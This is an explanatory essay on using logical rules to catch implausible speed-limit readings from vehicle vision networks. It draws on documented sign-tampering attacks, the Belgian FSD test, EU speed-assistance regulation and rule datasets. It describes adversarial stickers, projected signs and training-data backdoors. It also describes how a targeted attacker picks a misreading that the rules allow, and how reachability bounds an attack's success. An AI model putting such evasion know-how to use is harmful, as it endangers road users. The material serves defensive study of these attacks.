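# Using Logical Rules to Catch Implausible Outputs of Neural Perception

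## Misread signs and the idea of a consistency check

A consistency check tests whether a neural network's outputs can all be true together, given stated knowledge about the world. A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following steps written by a programmer. In modern cars, such networks find lanes, pedestrians and road signs in camera images, and they sometimes make mistakes that few people would make. A consistency check compares the network's output, such as a speed limit, with facts from elsewhere, such as the limits the law allows on that type of road, without examining the image itself. If the two cannot both be right, the check reports a conflict. Speed limits suit the method well because traffic law already consists of written rules and several misreadings on real cars have been documented.

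*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the results of eighteen months of work at the computer-security firm McAfee. ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems, the software that warns a driver or takes over part of the driving. The firm's researchers stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign and showed it to the camera of a 2016 Tesla. The camera, made by the supplier Mobileye, misread the sign as 85 mph. The cruise control on these cars could set its speed from the sign, and when the researchers tried this, the car began to accelerate towards 85. The driver braked well before it reached that speed. Many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration.

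The finding is narrow. The tests covered a Model S and a Model X with Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip, and Tesla stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016. A 2020 vehicle with a newer Mobileye camera did not make the mistake, though McAfee tested it very little. Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, reported that the effect depended on a particular sequence of events when the driver switched the function on, and that McAfee saw no serious risk to motorists. Still, no check between the camera and the accelerator rejected a limit of 85 mph on a road signed for 35.

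Both companies thanked the researchers, and neither announced plans to change the existing cameras. Mobileye was less welcoming in public. According to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, the company replied that the altered sign could fool a human driver too, that it had designed the system to support human drivers, and that self-driving cars would back up the camera with other data such as crowdsourced maps. I think the point about human drivers is only half right as a defence and actually shows something else.

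A driver might misread the digit at a glance, but one who knows American roads would be unlikely to conclude that a 35 mph street now allows 85. Knowledge of roads protects the driver more than sharp eyesight does, and a programmer can write down much of that knowledge.

A team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel that included Ben Nassi had already obtained a similar result without touching a sign. In the demonstration behind their paper *MobilBye* (2019), a drone projected a picture of a speed limit sign onto a building beside a narrow university street. A Mobileye 630 PRO in a passing Renault Captur then indicated that the limit had risen from 30 to 90 km/h. The car did not react, because the 630 PRO only informs the driver and cannot steer, brake or accelerate. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* reported that the unit ignored signs of the wrong shape but accepted signs of the wrong colour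 and size, and that projecting a sign for a tenth of a second was enough. The device behaved as if it had a rule about shape, but it lacked other rules that are just as easy to state, for example that a real sign does not vanish after a tenth of a second.

Mobileye's executives told Ars Technica that the demonstration exposed no vulnerability or flaw, because the system had seen an image of a street sign and accepted it. They expected the same level of recognition to be enough in semi-autonomous cars, where conflicting inputs such as GPS would limit the damage. Ars Technica's writer agreed that cross-checks are good practice but doubted that they would help if each layer of protection were very weak. Both sides expected something other than the camera to catch the false sign, but they disagreed about whether the camera had made an error.

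The Belgian case involved no attacker. In July 2026 Johanna.be, a non-profit that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, drove a Tesla Model 3 about 400 km over three days. The car ran FSD, short for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which performs most driving tasks while the driver watches the road. The group's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) reports that the car often recognised a 30 km/h sign correctly and then displayed a limit of 50. Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026) reports that the screen showed too high a limit on roughly 90% of the tested segments, and that the car exceeded 30 km/h on 16 of 29 segments in Brussels, with top speeds there averaging 44 km/h.

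The test covered one car, one software version and a selection of Belgian roads, so it cannot give a rate for Teslas in general. The car's speeds are also weaker evidence of a misreading than the limits shown on its screen. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page on the exemptions the company sought in Europe, says that FSD sometimes exceeds the detected limit to suit the surrounding traffic. A car doing 44 km/h may therefore have had the right limit and exceeded it. This does not explain a screen that shows 50 in a 30 zone, but a test from the driver's seat cannot establish where the 50 came from. If it came from an outdated map, then the kind of backup that Mobileye had recommended in 2020 overruled a correct camera reading.

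Tesla did not respond to Reuters, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). Earlier that month, the company had released a study reporting that its cars do not speed excessively under FSD. The Flemish transport ministry, which had approved FSD in Belgium, called it a learning system and held the driver fully responsible. This puts drivers in an awkward position when the car gives them the wrong limit. On 3 November, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved a change that lets the software exceed limits by at most 10%, down from 50% (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). EU member states may vote on wider approval on 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026). The smaller margin does not correct a misread limit. If the software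 reads a 30 km/h limit as 50, the car may do 55, whereas the old margin allowed 45 on a correctly read 30.

The three wrong values differ in which checks would catch them. Almost no road in the United States has a limit of 85 mph, so a list of legal values would have rejected the reading from the taped sign. Such a list would have accepted 90 km/h, because many countries use that limit on rural roads, but a rule based on road type would have rejected it on a university street. The Belgian error can pass both tests. *Brussels, City 30*, from the Brussels-Capital Region, gives 30 km/h as the general rule and 50 or 70 on certain major roads, so 50 is an ordinary limit in the city and wrong only on that particular street. An attacker who knows the rules will therefore prefer a false 50 to a false 85. To catch a false 50, a check needs either that street's speed limit or the car's own sign reading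 from a few seconds earlier, which in the Belgian case contradicted the screen.

### How a network turns a picture into a speed limit

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each point. A classifier is a network that assigns this grid a label from a fixed list, here the list of road signs, through many layers of multiplication and addition. The multipliers, called weights, come from training. Developers run the network on thousands of labelled photographs, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct labels more probable.

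The last layer produces one score for each label. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the scores, the probability of label i is

p(i) = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_n)).

Suppose a classifier gives a taped sign a score of 4 for "limit 85", 2 for "limit 35" and 1 for "limit 45", and all other labels have negligible probability. The probabilities are then 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, so the classifier outputs "limit 85". Doubling all three scores keeps their order but raises the probability of "limit 85" to 98%, even though the sign has not changed.

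That figure compares the labels on the list, though people often take it for the chance that the reading is correct. The formula divides the full 100% among those labels even when the picture shows a billboard. Training also tends to push the scores apart, because larger gaps give the correct labels higher probabilities on the training pictures. Developers can measure whether readings with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time on ordinary photographs, and adjust the network if they are not, but this does not guarantee the same accuracy on pictures unlike those in the sample. The classifier in McAfee's laboratory read a 35 mph sign correctly with 95.93% confidence, and it also read the sign correctly with stickers in random places. It read 45 when the researchers designed the stickers to cause that error. An alarm that sounds only at low confidence would miss many such errors, which is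 a good reason to check the reading against something outside the network.

### Attacks, backdoors and dirt

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a network misread it. The alteration can be slight because a classifier's scores depend on thousands of pixels, and many small changes that push a score in the same direction add up to a large change. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Only a targeted attacker can therefore choose a wrong label that the rules allow.

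Some attacks change only a digital image, while others, like the tape and the projection, alter the scene in front of the camera. Beene recounts that in 2017 researchers found that four stickers on a stop sign could make a vision system see a 45 mph speed limit. Missy Cummings, then a robotics professor at Duke University, told Beene this worried her because an attacker needs no access to the car's computer: "you just have to access the world that we're in". Keeping the network secret gives limited protection. McAfee's researchers developed their stickers against their own classifier, and the stickers also fooled the Mobileye camera, a closed commercial product.

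A backdoor enters earlier, during training. An attacker who can tamper with the training pictures adds some that pair a trigger, such as a small mark on the sign, with a false label. The trained network reads ordinary signs as well as an untampered one, but gives the attacker's label when the trigger appears. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor because the test pictures do not contain the trigger.

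Natural corruption is unintended damage to the image, such as mud or snow on the sign, fog, glare, faded paint or a blurred frame. It tends to cause confusion between signs that look alike, and these errors may or may not break a rule. Errors can also occur without any damage to the image. Researchers at the University of Queensland (2026), who spent 100 days with Tesla's FSD, had to intervene more than 90% of the time at time-restricted limits such as school zones. In one case the car obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening, long after school hours. The car had the right number from the sign, but the limit was not in force, so a consistency check would have needed the time of day to catch the error.

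A consistency check uses only the outputs, so it applies whatever the cause of an error. A reading of 85 mph breaks the same rule whether tape, a backdoor or mud produced it. The cause does affect how often the rule helps, because mud falls at random, while an attacker can choose a misreading that doesn't break the rule.

### From camera to rule and back

The taped sign can illustrate one full round of a check. In the perception step, the network finds the sign in the camera frame and returns its probabilities, with "limit 85" highest at 84.4%. A program then translates this output into symbols. It turns the label into a concept, a symbol such as "limit 85" that rules can operate on, and adds context, meaning information that does not come from the output under test. Here the context might be a map entry that places the car on an urban street. If the program keeps only the winning label,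 the translation loses the 11.4% probability for the correct answer.

Next the program tests the symbols against its rules. One rule might be that the limit on a sign that applies to an urban street must be a value the law permits on urban streets. If 85 is not a permitted value, the reading and the map entry together form a violation, a set of outputs that breaks a rule, and the program flags it. The camera may still be right, because the map may be out of date and the car may be on a new motorway, or the author of the rule may have forgotten an exception.

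The car then has to respond, perhaps by keeping the previous limit, waiting for another look at the sign or letting the driver decide. InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion* describes a modest response of this kind already used in European FSD, which shows its best estimate with a small question mark when it cannot determine the limit.

Everything up to this point has to happen while the car is moving. Retraining happens later at the developer's site, where engineers collect the flagged frames, establish what the signs really showed and train the network again. The new network then goes into the car, and the cycle repeats. The weakness of this cycle is that it collects only errors that the rules exposed, so if the network misreads a sign as 50 without breaking a rule, the engineers won't find the error this way.

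Researchers call a system neurosymbolic when it combines a neural network, which learns from examples, with explicit symbols and rules that a program can reason over. Such a system can use the same rule to detect an error, correct it or train the network, and each use carries different risks. Detection is the least demanding use, because the rule only has to show that something does not fit. Its risks are false alarms and missed errors.

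Correction has to supply a better answer. The simplest method is to remove the forbidden label and divide its probability among the remaining labels in proportion to their scores. In the example above, removing "limit 85" leaves 73% for 35 and 27% for 45, so the system picks 35, the true limit. But if the tape had been on a 45 mph sign and produced the same scores, the correction would still have given 35, which is legal but wrong. If the system then passed on that answer without the flag, nobody would know about the conflict.

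During training, developers add a constraint penalty to the loss. The penalty grows as the outputs violate the rules, for instance with the probability that the network gives to illegal limits. This works even on pictures without labels, because a reading of 85 on an urban street breaks the rule whatever the sign really said. However, the network can lower the penalty without learning to read the sign. If it is retrained and now reads the taped 35 as 45, its output satisfies the rule but is still wrong, and the rule can no longer expose the error.

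## Turning traffic law and road facts into rules

The rule that rejected 85 mph on an urban street came from traffic law. Other rules come from the design of signs, how limits change over time, or comparing two sources, such as the camera and a map. A rule's origin largely determines how firmly it holds and who must keep it current.

### Where rules come from

Definitions are the firmest source of rules. In the United States, road sign definitions come from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), whose sign manual, *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), requires every stop sign to be an octagon and reserves that shape for stop signs. A programmer can therefore write a rule that a sign is a stop sign if and only if it has eight sides. The rule for speed limit signs works in only one direction. A speed limit sign should be rectangular, but a rectangular sign may be something else, because FHWA makes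 rectangles the default for all regulatory signs, and guide signs and some warning signs are also rectangular.

FHWA rarely revises these definitions and publishes the changes when it does, so the rules need little upkeep. However, the definitions describe the physical sign, which may look different in an image. For example, a second sign mounted on the back of a stop sign can stick out past its edges, so the combined outline is no longer an octagon. The manual discourages this but does not forbid it.

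The manual's wording helps determine how strict each rule should be. Its standards use "shall", its guidance uses "should" and its options use "may". A "shall" is a good candidate for a hard rule, which allows no exception, and a "should" for a soft rule, which carries a weight. A "may" often points to an exception that another rule has to accommodate. *Speed limit sign (R2-1)*, the Washington Administrative Code's version of the speed limit provisions, uses "shall" for the requirement that limits be multiples of 5 mph and "should" for the recommendation that no more than three limits appear on any one sign.

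Traffic law supplies the permitted speed limit values and the maximum for each type of road. These rules are fixed at any given time, but many different bodies can change them. According to the Texas Department of Transportation's page *Setting speed limits*, the general maximum is 70 mph, and a state commission can set higher limits on suitable highways. Local governments, not the department, set the limits on city streets and county roads. A company that wants the limit on every street in Texas would have to collect it from many offices.

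Rules about physics and time do not depend on traffic law. The limit on a metal sign does not change from one video frame to the next, and the sign stays in place. At 30 frames per second, the drone's projection in the *MobilBye* experiment lasted three frames, so a rule that made the car wait for fifteen frames before accepting a sign would have rejected it. Nobody has to update such a rule, but an engineer has to choose the threshold, and a passing lorry can hide a real sign for all but a few frames. The rule should therefore be soft, or should only delay the car's response until the car has more evidence.

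Agreement between sources is the weakest basis for a rule because either source may be wrong. It is still very useful, since cameras and maps tend to go wrong in different places. A map can supply the speed limit when a tree hides the sign, and a camera can read a new sign that isn't on the map yet. *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems* (van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard, 2025), a guideline from an industry association, calls the two sources complementary. This kind of rule takes the most work to maintain, because the map company has to keep the data current and the carmaker has to get the data into the car.

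### An invented state and its four rules

Real traffic codes are too long for a worked example, so this one uses an invented US state. Its speed limit signs range from 15 to 70 mph in steps of 5, and no urban street may have a limit above 45 mph. This gives twelve permitted values, seven of which are possible on urban streets. The steps follow real practice; for example, the Delaware Administrative Code's *Speed Limit Sign (R2-1)* requires multiples of 5 mph.

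First-order logic is a notation for statements about objects, their properties and the relations between them. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". The four rules need six relations:

- Reads(s, v): the network reads sign s as a limit of v mph.
- On(s, r): sign s sets the limit for road segment r.
- Urban(r): the map classes segment r as an urban street.
- Map(r, w): the map gives w mph as the limit on segment r.
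- Latest(s, t): s is the last sign the car has passed that applies to it at time t.
- Shows(t, w): the car's screen shows a limit of w mph at time t.

The permitted-value rule requires every limit that the network reads to be one of the state's twelve values:

∀s ∀v (Reads(s, v) → v ∈ {15, 20, 25, …, 70})

The urban cap requires a sign for an urban street to show no more than 45:

∀s ∀r ∀v (Reads(s, v) ∧ On(s, r) ∧ Urban(r) → v ≤ 45)

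The map rule requires the sign and the map to give the same limit for the same segment:

∀s ∀r ∀v ∀w (Reads(s, v) ∧ On(s, r) ∧ Map(r, w) → v = w)

The display rule requires the screen to show the limit from the latest sign that applies:

∀s ∀t ∀v ∀w (Latest(s, t) ∧ Reads(s, v) ∧ Shows(t, w) → v = w)

Suppose McAfee's taped sign stood on an urban street in this state and the map listed a limit of 35. The reading of 85 would break the permitted-value rule, the urban cap and the map rule. It would not break the display rule if the screen also showed 85, because that rule only compares two values inside the car. The Belgian Tesla that recognised a 30 km/h sign and then displayed 50 would break the display rule, even without a map.

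An "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. If the map has no limit for a street, no reading can violate the map rule there. If the network misses a sign, all four rules hold, even though the car may be showing the limit from the previous road. To catch missed signs, a programmer has to add a rule that requires an output, such as one saying that the network must read a sign wherever the map records one. The urban cap also depends on the map for the road type, so one bad map entry can make two rules give wrong results.

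### Exceptions

Roadworks almost always break the map rule. If workers put up a temporary 35 sign on a road with a normal limit of 55, the camera's reading of 35 is right and the map is out of date. A hard map rule would reject a sign that protects the workers, so the rule has to be soft. Roadworks usually lower a limit, so a sign below the map's value is more plausible than one above it, and the rule can weight the two cases differently. If the road authority publishes its plans, the programmer can also add an exception or a new value for a specific place, with start and end dates. FHWA requires signs to be removed once the restriction ends, but crews may be late, and a forgotten sign looks the same as a valid one.

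Electronic signs change the speed limit with traffic or weather, so a map can record that a segment has variable limits but cannot reliably hold the current number. The map rule should be off on such segments, because disagreement with the map is not evidence of an error there. The permitted-value rule and the urban cap can remain hard as long as the law limits electronic signs to the same values. A rule that a sign's value stays constant over time also needs an exception, since an electronic sign can change while the car approaches it.

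Vehicle classes are better handled with more detailed concepts than with softer rules. FHWA lists speed limit plaques for trucks, for buses, for vehicles above a given weight and for night driving. An old table of state limits, FHWA's *Maximum Posted Speed Limits on Rural Interstates*, gives 55 mph for trucks and 70 for cars in California. If a network reads 55 from a truck plaque, it has read the number correctly, but a car's screen should still show 70. Softening the display rule would deal with this case but weaken the rule at every ordinary sign. It is better to replace the concept "limit 55" with "limit 55 for trucks" and keep the rule hard. The relation Latest already requires the sign to apply to the car, so the network, rather than the rule, has to handle the difference by reading the plaque. FHWA also has a plaque for minimum speeds, on which 40 means at least 40.

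At a border, the program has to change its whole table of values, and sometimes its units. The 2003 edition of the US manual, as quoted in the University of South Florida's *Speed Limit 5, Black and White*, allowed limits in multiples of 10 km/h or 5 mph. If a program reads a 50 km/h sign (about 31 mph) as 50 mph, the reading passes the permitted-value rule and the car may go 19 mph too fast. The concept should therefore include the unit as well as the number. The rules can be hard inside each country, but a conflict should count for less near the border, where a small error in position can select the wrong table.

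The clearest reason to date an entry is that the law can change. Suppose the invented state raises its urban cap from 45 to 50 on 1 July. A program that has only the old cap will flag correct readings of 50 in July, and one that receives the new cap early will accept false readings of 50 in June. If each cap has its own dated entry, engineers can send the update in advance and the program will switch caps on the right day. Changes can also be temporary. The Texas Transportation Code's *Temporary Speed Limits* lets the state commission order limits of at most 75 mph on all highways, which override any higher ones. An engineer who responded by deleting 80 and 85 from the table would have to remember to restore them when the order ended.

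Speed limits of 85 mph are rare, but they exist. Section 545.353 of the Texas Transportation Code allows them only on state highways designed for at least that speed. The Texas Tribune (2012) reported that the state had approved the limit for segments 5 and 6 of State Highway 130, a toll road. The operator owed the state an extra $100 million for a limit of 85 mph, compared with $67 million for 80 mph. SlashGear's *Here's Where You Can Find The Fastest Speed Limit Sign In America* confirms that the limit has applied since the road opened in 2012, and the Star-Telegram reports that the stretch is about 41 miles long.

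The rule against 85 should be a hard one, with a named exception for those 41 miles of State Highway 130. A single national list of permitted values would have to include 85 because of that road, and it would then accept McAfee's taped sign on every street in the country. A soft rule against 85 would be little better, because it would weaken the check everywhere to suit one road. Parts of the law already take the form of a rule with named exceptions. According to TxDOT, Texas allows 80 mph on parts of two interstate highways in ten named counties.

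### What the EU requires of speed assistance

European regulators had to settle many of the same questions for intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which shows drivers the speed limit and either warns them when they exceed it or limits the car's speed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the tests that an ISA system must pass before authorities approve a vehicle type. The details below follow the consolidated text of September 2023.

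The regulation distinguishes the applicable speed limit, which is the legal maximum for a given road and vehicle class, from the perceived speed limit, which is the value the system obtains. It also distinguishes signs with a number from implicit signs, which show either no number or a number with a line through it. Motorway signs and town entrance signs are implicit. Many implicit signs refer to the national speed limit, the regulation's term for a country's default maximum on a type of road.

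Even a system that recognizes an implicit sign perfectly needs to know the country to determine the speed limit. In the regulation's catalogue of signs, the start of a motorway means a limit of 120 km/h for a car in Belgium, 130 in Czechia and 140 in Bulgaria. The system must therefore detect the country or let the driver select it. Where limits differ between regions of a country, the manufacturer may use the value that is more common in the country as a whole.

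This last provision affects Brussels, where the general limit is 30 km/h. The catalogue gives 50 km/h as the expected response to the Belgian town sign and permits 30 if the system can determine the region. A car that shows 50 after a town sign in Brussels therefore counts as correct in the test. The error that Johanna.be reported still counts as incorrect, because the expected response to an explicit 30 sign is 30.

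Manufacturers may choose whether the system obtains the limit from observed signs, signals sent by roadside infrastructure, electronic maps, or a combination of these. In the test for roadworks signs, the system may also use reports from other vehicles, but the map must not contain the test signs beforehand. The text describes a camera together with satellite positioning and a digital map as "the preferred option with the greatest reliability". Manufacturers also decide which source prevails when sources conflict.

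To meet the accuracy requirement, a system must perceive the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the distance on a test drive, which is normally 400 km long. It must also be correct for at least 80% of the distance on each of three types of road: urban roads, non-urban roads, and motorways or similar. Each type must make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the distance must be in darkness. On a 400 km route with 100 km of urban roads, a system can pass after showing the wrong limit for 40 km, up to 20 km of it on urban roads. A separate test requires the system to recognise signs with numbers within two seconds of passing them.

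These percentages apply to fairly good conditions. The count leaves out stretches where the sign is partly hidden, missing or ambiguous, and it can leave out signs with time-of-day information, such as the school-zone limits that caused problems for the University of Queensland's Tesla. The signs must also be free of significant damage, including vandalism. If a stationary false sign looks very lifelike, the testers may agree to ignore the system's response to it. Black tape and a projected sign could both fall outside the test, so approval is not evidence that a system can resist attacks.

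The regulation requires manufacturers to maintain the accuracy for at least 14 years after they build the car. They must offer map updates at least once a year, free of charge for the first seven years, after which they may charge a reasonable fee. If the owner of an eight-year-old car declines to pay, the map rule will gradually produce more false alarms. The catalogue also contains entries that expire, such as two Czech designs for the start of a motorway and of an expressway, which were valid only until 31 December 2025. If a country changes the meaning of an implicit sign less than twelve months before a test, the testers disregard that sign unless the manufacturer wants it counted.

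When the system has no perceived limit because a sign is missing or unclear, it must tell the driver. It may still show an assumed limit, but only with a question mark beside it, as Tesla's European software does. Van der Laan and colleagues think the regulation doesn't define clearly enough how to treat assumed limits, identify the country, or handle roadworks limits that arrive from other vehicles. Consistency checks depend on this information, so two carmakers could follow the regulation and still build checks that disagree on the same street.

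### How the ROAD-R team wrote 243 rules

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) added 243 logical rules to a research dataset of 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. Human annotators had drawn boxes around road users and traffic lights and given each box labels from a list of 41. The labels name the agent, such as a cyclist, and its actions and location.

The rules use propositional logic, which has no variables and no "for every". Each rule is a clause, a list of labels joined by "or", some with "not" in front. For example, "not red or not green" means a traffic light cannot be both red and green. First-order rules translate easily into this form when the list of labels is short. Suppose a sign classifier has 17 labels, from 5 to 85 mph in steps of 5. The permitted-value rule of the invented state then becomes five clauses: not 5, not 10, not 75, not 80 and not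 85. The urban cap becomes eight clauses, from "not urban or not 50" to "not urban or not 85".

Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote an initial set of rules by hand, removed every rule that followed from the others, and kept only those that all the human labels in the dataset satisfied. A program then checked the remaining rules for redundancy. In the example above, removing the implied rules would delete three of the eight urban clauses, because the state already forbids 75, 80 and 85 on every road.

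This deletion is harmless if the dataset is fixed but risky if the law can change. If the state later permits 75 mph on motorways, an engineer will remove the clause "not 75". The remaining clauses will then allow a reading of 75 on an urban street, because the clause that ruled it out there was deleted earlier. Keeping the first-order rules as the master copy and regenerating the clauses after every change prevents this.

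The third step protects against rules that are too strict, but it makes the rules depend on how the annotators labelled the data. The team sensibly left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings", because people often cross elsewhere. They also dropped the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time, because some human labels wrongly contained both. That rule is true, and its conflicts with the labels could have been used to find the labelling errors. The final list also includes false rules. One is "A cyclist cannot brake", which presumably passed because the label for braking refers to a vehicle's brake lights. Another prevents a traffic light from being red and amber together, although British lights show both just before green.

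Most of the rules are simpler than these. Of the 243 rules, 214 forbid two labels from applying to the same box. For example, a traffic light cannot turn left. Two rules require a label: every box must have an agent, and every agent except a traffic light must have a location. Together, the rules allow about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible label combinations, or roughly one in 440,000.

The team then ran six video-recognition networks on the dataset, and more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule. All six networks sometimes reported a light as both red and green. But most predictions broke about two rules, and an empty prediction breaks exactly two, the ones that require an agent and a location. Much of the 90% may therefore come from boxes in which the networks recognised nothing, which is less worrying than a contradiction.

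Giunchiglia and colleagues considered the effort of writing the rules negligible compared with that of labelling the videos. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) later reused the same dataset and rules. The comparison slightly understates the effort of writing rules, because the rules, unlike a finished dataset, may need updating when traffic law changes.

### Traffic law that a program can read

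*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys attempts to translate the law itself into logic. Much of this work uses temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually", and in some versions time limits in seconds. Several groups have expressed parts of German traffic law this way, including rules on safe distance and overtaking. The same notation can express a stability rule for speed limits: whenever the displayed limit changes, the car must have passed a sign, entered another road or received new data within the previous two seconds.

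Some versions of temporal logic also measure how far a situation is from breaking a rule, which is useful for scoring soft rules. Another approach, the rulebook, ranks rules so that a car can break a minor one to obey a major one, for instance by crossing a line to avoid a collision. Rulebooks deal with driving decisions, but the same kind of ranking can be applied to perception. A designer could rank agreement with a roadworks sign above agreement with the map, and the car would then accept the temporary speed limit of 35 without anyone adjusting weights.

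Translating traffic law into rules is still slow. One project in the survey turns legal text into structured English and then into Boolean logic, and legal experts check that the result still matches the law's intent. In 2021 FHWA began developing a prototype database of traffic regulations for automated vehicles. Manas and colleagues describe encoding an entire traffic code as arduous and note that researchers often start with a subset, such as highway driving. A speed limit check is a good subset to start with because it consists mostly of numbers, road types and dates, while a rule about "sufficient" distance first requires someone to decide what is sufficient.

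Language models could speed this up, but the evidence so far is thin. The survey describes a system by Cai and colleagues that retrieves the traffic laws relevant to a scene and has a language model interpret them. For example, when the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, the system finds the relevant law and the model concludes that the car should stop. The survey calls the method experimental and gives no error rate. The model also interprets the law during the drive, so nobody can check its interpretation before the car acts on it.

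Having the model draft rules in advance would be safer, because a lawyer and an engineer could review them. The engineer could also test each draft against a register of real signs, much as the ROAD-R team tested its rules against human labels. A draft that omitted State Highway 130 would fail by rejecting a real sign. But this test finds only rules that are too strict. It would not detect a missing 45 mph cap on urban streets, because the rules would still accept every real sign in the register.

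## Working out which errors the rules can expose

To find out whether the rules reject enough errors, an engineer has to test them on false readings. This does not require a camera or a trained network. The list of labels is short, so the engineer can go through every mistake the network could make and note which ones break a rule.

### Counting the wrong readings

An urban street in the invented state has a true limit of 35 mph. Of the classifier's 17 labels, which run from 5 to 85 mph, 16 are wrong for this street, and 10 of those are too high. The permitted-value rule flags 5, 10, 75, 80 and 85, and the urban cap flags every reading above 45. The map rule flags every wrong reading as long as the map correctly lists 35.

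| Rule | Wrong readings flagged (of 16) | Too-high readings flagged (of 10) | Too-high readings that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted values | 5 | 3 | 40 to 70 |
| Urban cap | 8 | 8 | 40 and 45 |
| Both of these | 10 | 8 | 40 and 45 |
| Map rule, map correct | 16 | 10 | none |

Without the map, the rules flag 10 of the 16 wrong readings, or 62.5%. This would be the chance of catching an error only if the network made all 16 mistakes equally often. Let q(v) be the share of the network's errors that produce the reading v, and let f(v) be 1 if the rules flag v and 0 if they do not. Then

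catch rate = Σ q(v) · f(v),

where the sum runs over the wrong readings. Suppose dirt causes 100 misreadings of 35 mph signs, of which 50 come out as 30, 30 as 45 and 20 as 85. The rules flag only the last group, so the catch rate is 20%. Engineers can measure the real shares by running the network on dirty and blurred pictures of known signs.

An attacker who picks 40 or 45 always evades both the permitted-value rule and the urban cap, however high the average catch rate is. Adding rules against other values would raise that average but still wouldn't catch this attacker.

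The cap still limits how far a false reading can exceed the true speed limit. On this street, a reading can be up to 50 mph too high without any rules, but at most 10 mph too high with the cap. The cap helps less on slower streets. Where the true limit is 15 mph, six false higher values pass, and the highest, 45 mph, is 30 mph too high.

The map rule closes this gap only where the map is right. If the city has just lowered the limit from 45 to 35 and the map still lists 45, the rule flags a correct reading of 35 and accepts an incorrect reading of 45. The rule's coverage therefore depends on how often the map is wrong and which wrong values it contains.

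### Reachability

The table covers one street, but an attack may meet the same rules in many situations. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, introduced a measure for this called reachability. It is the largest share of cases in which the rules would let an attacker's chosen output through:

R(y) = max over z of Pr over c [K(z, c) = y]

Here y is the output the attacker wants, z is a concept the network might extract from the image, c is the context, and K(z, c) is the output that the rules give for z and c. To calculate R(y), an engineer finds, for each concept z, the share of cases in which K(z, c) = y, and keeps the largest share.

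In one of the team's tasks, a network reads a handwritten digit and a program adds a known number from 0 to 9. Suppose the attacker wants the answer 9. If the attack makes the network read the digit as a 4, the answer is 9 only when the known number is 5, which happens in about one case in ten. No other digit produces 9 more often, so the reachability of 9 is about 0.1.

If the program multiplies instead, the answer 0 has a reachability of 1, because a digit misread as 0 gives 0 when multiplied by any number. The answer 13 has a reachability of 0, because no two digits multiply to 13. The team explains this by 13 being prime, but it also matters that 13 is greater than 9, because the prime 7 is reachable as 1 × 7.

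The calculation is simpler for speed limits because the output is the reading itself. Only the concept "limit 65" can lead to an accepted limit of 65, so its reachability is the share of signs at which the rules accept 65. If 60% of the signs stand on urban streets, the permitted-value rule and the urban cap give 65 a reachability of 0.4. They give 45 a reachability of 1 and 85 a reachability of 0.

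If the map wrongly lists 45 for ten of 1,000 signs whose true limit is not 45, adding the map rule lowers the reachability of 45 from 1 to 0.01.

### Why reachability limits an attack

The attack success rate is the share of eligible inputs on which the attacker gets the desired result. For a targeted attack, Corallo and colleagues count an input as eligible if the network gets it right without the trigger and the correct answer is not already the target. They calculate reachability over the same inputs.

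If the trigger always makes the network output the same concept z, the attack can succeed only where the context leads from z to y. Its success rate cannot exceed R(y), which is the largest share of cases where this happens for any single z. An engineer can calculate this limit without training a network or knowing how the attack works.

A real trigger may make one picture look like a 4 and another like an 8. The limit still holds on average, provided that the context is independent of the image. Let q(z) now be the share of triggered images that the network reads as z, and let s(z) be the share of contexts that lead from z to y. Then

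attack success rate = Σ q(z) · s(z) ≤ Σ q(z) · R(y) = R(y).

The inequality holds because no s(z) is larger than R(y), and the last step holds because the shares q(z) add up to 1. In the addition task, an image read as a 4 must be paired with the number 5 to give 9, and an image read as an 8 must be paired with the number 1. Either way, the attacker needs one particular number out of ten, so mixing the two readings doesn't help the attacker.

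This argument requires independence. Suppose that pictures of digits below 5 always came with the number 5, and all other pictures with the number 1. A trigger that turned the low digits into a 4 and the others into an 8 would produce 9 every time. If both groups are the same size, the reachability of 9 is 0.5, so the attack would exceed the supposed limit.

A speed limit check does not have this weakness. A false 65 can pass only at signs where the rules accept 65, no matter how the trigger's effect varies from picture to picture. Only one concept leads to each output, so the attacker cannot gain by matching different concepts to different contexts.

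However, the attacker must not be able to change the context. If the network reads both the speed limit and the road type from the same picture, one alteration may change both. A trigger that produced "limit 65" and "motorway" together would pass the urban cap on every street, and its success rate could reach 100% instead of 40%. Reachability is then 1 if any combination of concepts leads to the target and 0 if none does. This is a strong reason to take the road type from a map and satellite positioning. A separate detector using the same picture helps only to the extent that the attack fails to fool it too.

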